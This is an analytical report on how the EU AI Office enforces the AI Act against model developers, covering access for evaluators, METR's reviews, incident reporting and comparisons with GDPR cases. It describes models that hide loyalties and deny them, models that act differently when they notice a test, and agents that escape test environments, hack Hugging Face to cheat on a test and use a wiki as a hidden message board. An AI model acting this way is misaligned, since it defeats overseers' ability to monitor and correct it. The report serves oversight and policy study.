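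This seems to support Casper and colleagues, but the comparison is limited because only one team worked through the API, and the others had both the weights and the training data. The data included documents about the biases that the model exploited, so a team could search it for clues. Access to the weights alone might have helped less.

*AuditBench* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of white-box access. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, which the models deny when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. White-box tools, which examine a model's internals, sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to generate many varied prompts. The value of deep access depends on the methods for using it, which were still immature in early 2026.

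Evaluators can change a model's internal state during a test only if they have access to its activations. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic weakened the internal patterns linked to noticing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some scenarios. If the AI Office suspected that a model behaved well only when observed, it would want to repeat that experiment, but it could not do so if the provider offered only an API.

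### What METR could conclude from Anthropic's documents

An evaluator can learn how a developer tested a model and what it found from documents and internal logs, but not from the model's weights. The best evidence of the value of these records comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic held that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It had much less faith in the safeguards and training,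 and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

Confidential examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. A regulator could learn this kind of thing through a request for information, but not from the model itself. However, METR could not check the company's account against the underlying records.

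An earlier review shows why documents and independent tests work best together. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the argument rested on a staff survey in which, METR found, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. An AI Office that had received the same report but had not tested the model could have reached the wrong conclusion or been unable to reach one.

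METR had much deeper access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From August to October 2026, it saw internal training metrics and scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

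Even with this access, METR's team remained very uncertain. Most of them thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) know even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. A provider has no comparable right to edit the Commission's findings, although the Commission must protect trade secrets when it publishes them.

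Even a company that wants to find its own mistakes can miss some. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, in transcripts the company found later while gathering files for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. If the AI Office had asked in July for all such incidents, it would have received an incomplete answer and had no easy way of noticing.

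In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should produce their own evidence. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. If this is right, the AI Office should ask providers less often whether they consider their models safe, and request transcripts, test settings and failed tests more often. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to interview staff, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The AI Act does not give the AI Office the power to interview model providers' staff.

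### Testing without the provider's help

As an ordinary API customer, the AI Office can test most closed models, with their filters in place, for dangerous knowledge, resistance to known attacks and performance on long tasks. The provider can change the model during the test, limit the number of requests or close the account. Many providers' terms also forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so a thorough tester may look like an attacker and lose access automatically.

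Open-weight models are much easier to evaluate, and many of the leading ones are Chinese. Once the AI Office has downloaded the weights, it can read the model's full reasoning, fine-tune it and study its activations, without the developer knowing which tests it runs. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated three DeepSeek models on its own servers. When it used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The US government had a stake in the result, but anyone with the weights can check it.

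The main costs are computers and skilled staff. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory and can run it. Retraining every parameter by the usual method takes about 16 bytes for each:

671 × 10⁹ × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 terabytes

That would fill at least ten such servers, although methods that adjust a small share of the parameters need far less. A public authority could easily rent this much capacity.

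Fine-tuning is particularly relevant to evaluating open models because users can fine-tune them too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) makes this point about any model that users can modify. If a few hours of training remove a model's safeguards, the AI Office should assess the model's risk without them.

The AI Office could learn more about the inner workings of an open-weight model from a Chinese developer that ignores its letters than about those of a closed model from a Californian company that replies but does not share the weights. However, open weights do not come with the training data, which probably helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing game. They also do not reveal anything about stronger versions the developer has kept for itself, or about the filters and monitoring on its own chatbot. Some Chinese developers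 keep their best models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, and the AI Office would have to buy API access to evaluate these.

### Deep access without moving the weights

Developers of closed models have good reason not to send copies of their weights to the AI Office. White-box access carries risks even without a copy, because an evaluator who can see activations and gradients (which show how to adjust each weight) might reconstruct parts of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests reducing this risk by providing an API that allows deep inspection while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or by testing on the developer's premises.

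*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes testing on the premises as preferable but unfeasible at the time. Some developers have since allowed it. METR lists among its publications two exercises in 2026 in which one of its employees spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn. An employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also took part in the OpenAI exercise. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Testing from outside the companies would probably have missed them, because customers never see these systems.

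In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This arrangement lets evaluators use the company's own tools without moving the model weights. But company equipment can record everything evaluators do, which is a problem for a regulator that wants to keep its tests secret. The Commission could ask to bring its own computers, but the developer would then worry about confidential information leaving on them.

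Remote access avoids travel but makes it harder for evaluators to know which model they are testing. A provider could, deliberately or by mistake, connect them to a different version from the one it sells. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published, and found measurable differences in 11. The AI Office could compare the model it is given with the public API in the same way, but differences would be hard to interpret if it had asked for a version without filters. The provider could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, but evaluators would need access to the servers to check that the fingerprint belonged to the model in use.

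This work takes money and time. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, and acknowledges that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months. Evaluators are also targets for attackers, who stole one of METR's keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A US developer would cite such incidents when objecting to an expert appointed by the Commission.

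### Using this research in a dispute over access

If a provider offered an API but refused to hand over its weights, the Commission could cite the team that failed in Anthropic's auditing game with only an API. The provider could reply that black-box tools did best in *AuditBench*, so a demand for weights was disproportionate. EU courts generally leave complex technical judgments to the Commission but check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, as the Court of Justice held in the merger case *Tetra Laval* (2005). The Commission would have a stronger case if it first ran the black-box tests and explained which question they left unanswered.

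The experiments cannot show whether a particular demand is necessary, because the researchers planted the flaws and knew the right answers, which no one knows for a commercial model. The blue team in the sandbagging game also made a high number of false accusations. A researcher can publish a tentative suspicion, but the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" to order a provider to add safeguards, and the provider could cite the blue team's record to challenge evidence gathered with the same methods.

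METR's work is also an imperfect guide to a forced evaluation because the companies chose to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Meta did so after refusing to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests some developers object less to outside scrutiny than to scrutiny by a regulator. Evaluators of an unwilling provider would get the access listed in the Commission's decision, but perhaps none of the help they need to use it, such as working software and engineers who explain the data.

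## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent written questions to more than 30 developers. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal model evaluation, proceedings, a market measure or a fine against any provider.

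The Act does not require the Commission to publish its requests, so much of the record comes from interviews, press briefings and unnamed officials.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests | The Commission confirms the requests; the exact date comes from a lawyer who represents providers |
| 7 September | The Commission has an incident report from OpenAI about a wiki in Graz | The Commission, to Reuters |
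| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Press |
| 9 October | The scientific panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | The Commission |
| October | OpenAI and Anthropic receive requests about the summer's incidents | The Commission confirms the requests; the month comes from Bloomberg |
| Early December | Both companies have replied | The Commission, to Bloomberg |
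| December or January | The Commission may open formal proceedings against both | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg |

### The first requests

The August requests covered two subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. On safety and security, the AI Office asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

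The other subject was copyright and transparency. The AI Office wrote to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. The Commission calls informal talks its first tool of choice, but they had not worked with the developers that left those questions unanswered.

Press accounts count the companies differently. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received the copyright questions, while Cornelißen gives more than 30 as the total for copyright and security together. Mätzler, whose firm sells representative services to model providers, says those with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Both counts can be right, because the AI Office may have asked all the companies about copyright and a smaller group about security as well.

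The Commission did not publish a list of who received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but not every provider, because the Office had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had received a request.

Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa in October that the Commission had also made binding requests to several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The article does not name the companies or give the subject of the requests. Copyright is a plausible guess, because providers must publish a summary of training data even for open-weight models that are exempt from most of the paperwork.

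Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a new request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply. This procedure is milder than "binding" suggests. The Commission may therefore not intend to fine anyone for ignoring the August letter alone, even if the Act would let it.

The Commission has not published the deadlines. It has confirmed replies only from OpenAI and Anthropic, to its later questions about incidents. No company has publicly refused to answer, but the Commission has not said whether the Chinese companies replied.

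### The incidents and what the Commission heard about them

While the AI Office was preparing its first requests, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes the best-known case. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

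| Developer | What happened | When it became public | What the developer told the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models hacked Hugging Face | July 2026 | Notified it under the AI Act, according to Euractiv |
| Anthropic | Models gained access to three outside organisations | July 2026 | Supplied documents voluntarily, according to Euronews |
| OpenAI | Agents used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board | 5 September 2026 | Filed an incident report, which the Commission confirmed on 7 September |
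| OpenAI | Agents escaped a test in May and reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software | 11 September 2026 | Filed no report |
| Google | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords | 18 September 2026 | Nothing on the public record |

The Google and RubyGems entries draw on Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report on RubyGems that the Act required. The public learned of the RubyGems case from outside researchers about four months after it happened.

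Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Regnier, the Commission spokesperson, would not say when OpenAI's report on the Graz wiki arrived. Cornelißen cites an account in The Next Web that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it. If that account is correct, a report filed in early September could have been several weeks late.

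OpenAI could dispute that it had to report every case. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A message on a university town's wiki hardly meets this definition, and a break-in at a software library meets it only if the damage was serious. Under the stricter Code of Practice, signatories including OpenAI and Anthropic agree to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code is voluntary, but a company that relies on it to show compliance will find it awkward to argue that it need not keep one of the Code's main commitments.

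The AI Office also has few ways to discover incidents that a developer keeps quiet about or has not noticed. It now has a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, alongside the whistleblower tool. None of these would necessarily have revealed the RubyGems case, because security researchers and the site's operators were the people most likely to notice it.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests

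Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether either had received a formal request. According to an Agence Europe report that Cornelißen cites, the August requests went mainly to companies that had no informal exchange with the AI Office. That suggests the Office had left out OpenAI and Anthropic, or at least had less reason to include them.

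By 12 October, Virkkunen had told dpa that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" them. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had judged that the documents the companies supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

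Virkkunen also gave a speech in Dublin on 14 October, which is evidence but not the confirmation that some reports took it to be. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that Virkkunen named no companies there. The speech covered the same topics as the August requests: security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

The European Commission's 25 November notice, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, confirms that the AI Office sent both companies requests about "recent loss-of-control incidents". The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. These questions differ from the August ones, so the October requests were probably a separate step.

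The scientific panel contributed some of the questions after its meeting on 9 October. Virkkunen's interview with dpa appeared within three days of that meeting, so it is unclear whether the panel's questions were in the first letters to the two companies or in a later one. A report from the news site Rapporteur, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a request for "additional information", which suggests a follow-up. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

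The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, and a request for information does not open them. "Investigating" is therefore accurate only in the everyday sense.

A request for "all instances" is demanding, since Anthropic missed an incident in its own first search. The Commission can fine a company even for an honest but incomplete answer if the company was at least negligent.

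### Whether the duties cover models still in testing

Most of the incidents happened during tests, and the Act excludes some testing from its scope. The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, and it usually ends months before release.

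Lawyers have questioned this. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around events such as placing a product on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. Constantin reports that other lawyers think testing falls entirely outside the Act because of its research exemption.

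Several provisions support the critics. Article 2 applies the model rules to providers who place models on the EU market, and excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before that point. Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If a laboratory trains and tests a model but never releases or otherwise uses it in the EU, these provisions leave the Commission very little to enforce.

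The Commission's best argument that providers' duties apply before release is in Article 55, which requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would add little if the duty covered only what happens after release. The Article 52 duty to notify the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can also arise during training. The Act's preamble adds that providers should take measures throughout a model's lifecycle and test it before its first release, although a preamble cannot override the articles.

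These provisions are compatible if the duties begin when a model is released but also cover how the developer built it. A company that sells a model in the EU would then have to show that it properly handled the risks of developing it, including any escape during a test, while a company that abandons a model before release would not. This reading seems the most convincing, and it gives the Commission much of what it wants, though only once a model is on the market.

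Whether the exemption applies depends largely on what counts as the same model. The Commission's guidelines treat all versions a developer builds from one large pre-training run as one model, including those it trains further after the first release. If a company sells a model in Europe and tests an experimental version of it in California, the Commission can argue that the model is already on the market and the exemption no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and a developer could reply that a version nobody in Europe can use is not on the European market.

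This may decide the Hugging Face case. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, then the company's flagship. If Sol was already available in the EU when it escaped, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. The other model would have to be assessed separately. The Commission has declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong its case is.

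The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", so the Act still applies to it. The Act defines this as a temporary trial of an AI system, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on how it performs its intended purpose. OpenAI did not plan to test its models on Hugging Face. To bring the break-in under this exception, the Commission would have to argue that a developer who leaves a route to the internet open is testing in the real world whether it means to or not, which stretches the definition.

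None of this makes the October requests unlawful. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and an escape during a test is good evidence of how well a company assesses risks in general, which is enough reason for the Commission to ask about it. Orders are harder to justify. The Commission cannot order a company to withdraw a model it has not released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin also pointed out to Soares that a developer can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

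The RubyGems incident in May and the Hugging Face breach in July also predate the Commission's power to fine, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 already applied, but EU law does not allow a heavier penalty than the one in force when the conduct took place. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice accepted that this principle covers competition fines. OpenAI could argue that the same principle rules out any fine for either incident.

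The Commission would do better to base a fine on what the companies did or failed to do from August onwards. If OpenAI had to report the RubyGems incident and knew about it in August, its silence after that date would be a continuing breach. A company's failure to update its risk assessment after an escape would also be a continuing breach. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That theory is weakest for a model the company never released, and much stronger for one it later sold in Europe without changing the safeguards.

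Virkkunen has said that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). They may be, but the Commission's broadest claim, that the duties apply from the first day of pre-training whatever happens to the model afterwards, stretches the text of the Act. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether that claim is right, and it will not do so until a provider challenges a decision.

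### ENISA's access to American models

The EU has had access to some of the most capable American models, apparently without compelling the companies to provide it. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, but does not give the legal basis.

The companies almost certainly gave the access voluntarily. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported before August that Anthropic had "offered" ENISA access to its Mythos model. In the same article, Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory, where necessary, once the Commission's powers took effect. To compel access under Article 92, the Commission would have had to consult the European AI Board and then adopt a formal decision. In December, its spokesperson said it had "only" sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information,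 which rules out such a decision.

This may not matter much in practice, since a tester with good access learns the same things whoever granted it. It matters more if the relationship worsens. A company that gives access voluntarily can choose the version, keep its filters on, limit the number of tests and withdraw the offer without risking a fine under Article 101 for refusing an evaluation. Its own government may also interfere, as the United States did when it restricted Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model in June 2026.

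The legal basis also limits what the Commission can do with the results, because only a formal evaluation allows it to request safeguards against a systemic risk. If ENISA found that GPT-6 Astra could attack a power grid, its results would greatly help the Commission start such an evaluation but could not replace it. OpenAI could instead offer the safeguards itself, which both sides would probably prefer.

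### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 people in late July. The two figures may describe much the same group at different times. Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, has recommended 160 staff, more than four times the number in the unit.

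Investigating the incidents could by itself keep 36 people busy. At least five incidents at three companies are already public, and METR expects a full investigation of each to take weeks or months. The AI Office also has to read the replies to its August requests, follow new models, and prepare evaluations that might have to stand up in court.

The AI Office can draw on a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two years. According to the European Commission's page *AI Scientific Panel*, most of them work in academia, and they serve in a personal capacity. The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed how to begin its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The panel has already improved the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. But its members have other jobs, and experts who spend a few days a month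 on the AI Act do not replace full-time investigators.

The Commission has also contracted specialists. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that they included METR, which was to help regulators spot signs that a model might evade human oversight. According to Mätzler, the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation.

In such a small field, it is hard to find evaluators who are both expert and independent. METR works for the Commission and also has staff with "employee-like access" at Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the scientific panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models with OpenAI. The Commission would have to weigh such ties before appointing either as an evaluator, and rivals of Anthropic and OpenAI would have reason to ask about them too.

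In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and two other organisations asked EU leaders to ensure there is capacity to verify what developers tell the AI Office, such as their compute use and test results. Uuk reports that the letter's supporters include two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Verification is a weakness in the AI Office's work so far. The Office now has the companies' own accounts of their incidents, but checking them takes more staff and better access than requesting them did.

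Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that besides money and staff, the Office needs political backing from the Commission to act immediately. That backing is harder to measure than staff numbers, and the Commission's first decision against an American developer will be better evidence of it than speeches.

### The possible first proceedings

Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

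The pace is not unusually slow. In its case against X under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened formal proceedings about two months after its first request for information and issued preliminary findings seven months later. It sent requests to the two AI developers in October, so a similar timetable would mean formal proceedings around the turn of the year and preliminary findings in the summer or early autumn of 2027. The absence of a fine after four months is therefore almost no evidence of whether the Commission is willing to impose one.

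OpenAI and Anthropic were always among the companies most likely to answer, so their replies are only mildly encouraging for the Commission. Both signed the Code of Practice, sell to European customers through Irish companies, and had already supplied documents voluntarily. Refusing would have lost them goodwill, and answering did not require them to hand over a model. The Commission has not yet demanded anything that either company has strong reasons to resist, such as access to its weights.

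The August letters to Chinese companies are a better test, because no major Chinese developer has signed the Code and some may have no one in the EU to receive a letter. If any of them did not reply, the next step, according to Euractiv, would be a second request under threat of a fine. The Commission has not said whether it has sent any second requests.

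## How other EU laws have fared against companies outside the EU

No developer has openly refused to answer the AI Office, so the best evidence of what might happen if one did comes from older laws. For several years regulators have used the GDPR and the Digital Services Act against foreign companies. Some of these companies had large offices in Dublin, while others had no staff, customers or money in the EU.

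### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells police and security agencies a tool to search them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million under the GDPR in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France later added €5.2 million because Clearview had sent no proof that it was complying, according to *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against Clearview AI*, a notice from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The Netherlands then fined the company €30.5 million and threatened up to €5.1 million more (Fortune, 2024).

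Without the extra Dutch penalty, that comes to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. No payment since then is publicly known.

The regulators struggled even to deliver their decisions to Clearview AI. Greece sent its notice through the foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that nobody from Clearview had turned up to receive it. Italy also tried its consulate and got no reply. An Italian commissioner later said he was working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify the company officially (Biometric Update, *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*).

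Greece never really began collecting the fine. The tax authority would normally do so, but the privacy regulator told Solomon that the debt could not even be registered, because Clearview had no economic activity in Europe. One Greek official said the regulator had never expected to get the money and had chosen the maximum fine to "name and shame" the company.

The French penalty shows the limits of daily penalties, which the AI Act does not clearly allow against model providers. France set the rate at €100,000 a day, so the €5.2 million penalty covers 52 days. The company had nothing to seize, so the daily penalty only added to a debt that France could not collect.

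Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU, but it has not always acted consistently with that position. It told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data, and in 2021 it answered a Greek resident's request for her data by asking for a photograph, according to Biometric Update. It also says it cannot delete French residents' pictures because a photograph does not reveal anyone's nationality.

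The company does seem to have stopped serving the EU. Solomon found that its tool was accessible there only through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Regulators may have contributed to this by also targeting Clearview's customers. Sweden's privacy authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they too risked heavy fines. But Clearview also had its own reason to leave, because staying out of the EU strengthens its legal argument. The regulators wanted it to delete Europeans' facial data, and there is no sign that it has.

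### Clearview's managers and the British case

Since they could not reach Clearview AI itself, regulators and campaigners began targeting the people who run it. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could lead to prison for executives, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

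Austrian law makes some breaches of the GDPR a crime. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, criminal procedure allows action against individual managers and enforcement across the EU. As a private group, noyb can only ask prosecutors to bring the "criminal charges" mentioned in the site's headline. An American executive who never travels to Europe may not worry much more about an Austrian criminal complaint than about a Greek fine.

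In Britain, by contrast, Clearview went to court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025. According to the judges' summary in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), "behavioural monitoring" can include collecting and sorting data automatically so that someone else can profile people later. The judges also held that the law covers a company whose work merely relates to monitoring by its customers. The regulator won on three of its four grounds (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025), but in December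 2025 the tribunal let Clearview appeal again.

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had apparently not given judgment by early December. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone's behaviour and argues that services to foreign states fall outside the law. The article's account of Clearview's case comes from Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. This suggests that the company fears the order more than the £7.5 million fine.

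If the regulator wins, the first tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, more than four years after the regulator imposed it. The judgment will not bind EU courts, though the judges are interpreting the EU's GDPR as well as the British version. The Commission should find it easier to establish jurisdiction under the AI Act, at least against a developer that sells access to its model in Europe, because such a company cannot plausibly say that it has no business there.

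### Companies that had no representative

The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Locatefamily.com 525,000 euros for having no representative in the EU, which made it hard for people to have their details removed (*Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com*, 2021). The website publishes addresses and phone numbers to help people find lost friends and relatives, often without the knowledge of the people it lists. It held data on about 700,000 Dutch residents.

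The website told the regulator that it was not in the EU and offered nothing there, but the regulator disagreed. It fined the website in December 2020 and threatened another €20,000 for every two weeks without a representative, up to €120,000, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2021), a law firm's blog. The extra penalty would have reached that limit after 12 weeks, bringing the total, including the fine, to €645,000.

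The Dutch regulator did not know for certain where the company was. Its technical research suggested Canada, and nine other European regulators and Canada's privacy commissioner helped with the investigation, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2021). The Dutch technology magazine Computable reported that when the regulator announced the fine in May 2021, it was unclear whether the website had appointed anyone. There is no public sign that the company paid the fine.

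The same authority had more success with WhatsApp. In 2014 it took action under an older Dutch law because WhatsApp had no representative in the Netherlands. Facebook, which already had a large office in Dublin, bought WhatsApp that year. Before the resulting fine became final, WhatsApp set up its own Irish establishment, so it no longer needed a representative.

In a more recent case, the Italian privacy authority fined an AI company, Character.AI, €158,000 in July 2026. Character.AI is a US service for chatting with fictional characters. The breaches listed in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, a news agency report, include appointing an EU representative late, poor information for users and weaknesses in protecting minors. As far as anyone knows, Locatefamily.com never appointed a representative at all. Character.AI presumably wanted to keep its European users, whereas Locatefamily.com, a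 free directory run from an unknown address, had little to lose in Europe.

### DeepSeek and OpenAI in Italy

On 28 January 2025 the Italian privacy authority asked DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, which personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

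The authority could not switch the chatbot off, although many reports called this order a block. The app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before the order. People who already had the app could generally still use it, and the website still worked. DeepSeek's open-weight models also stayed on public download sites.

Italy's competition and consumer regulator got further. In June 2025 it opened a case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers might be false. This time DeepSeek took part, and offered to make the warnings clearer, including in Italian, and to work on reducing false answers. The regulator made these commitments binding and announced in January 2026 that it had closed the case without a fine. DeepSeek risks a fine of up to €10 million if it breaks them.

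The consumer rules in that case also come from EU law, which DeepSeek had said did not apply to it. DeepSeek may have become more willing to deal with European regulators over the year. But the two authorities also wanted very different things. Adding a warning takes almost no effort, whereas DeepSeek would have to rebuild much of its service to satisfy a privacy regulator, because it stores its users' data in China.

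Germany had less success in stopping DeepSeek from sending data to China. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner asked the company to withdraw its app from German stores, stop the transfers or meet the legal conditions for them. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. This was a sensible way round DeepSeek's absence from the EU, since Apple and Google have offices and revenue there. However, Article 16 only requires them to examine the notice and decide for themselves whether to act on it. The app remained available in both companies' German stores after the notice.

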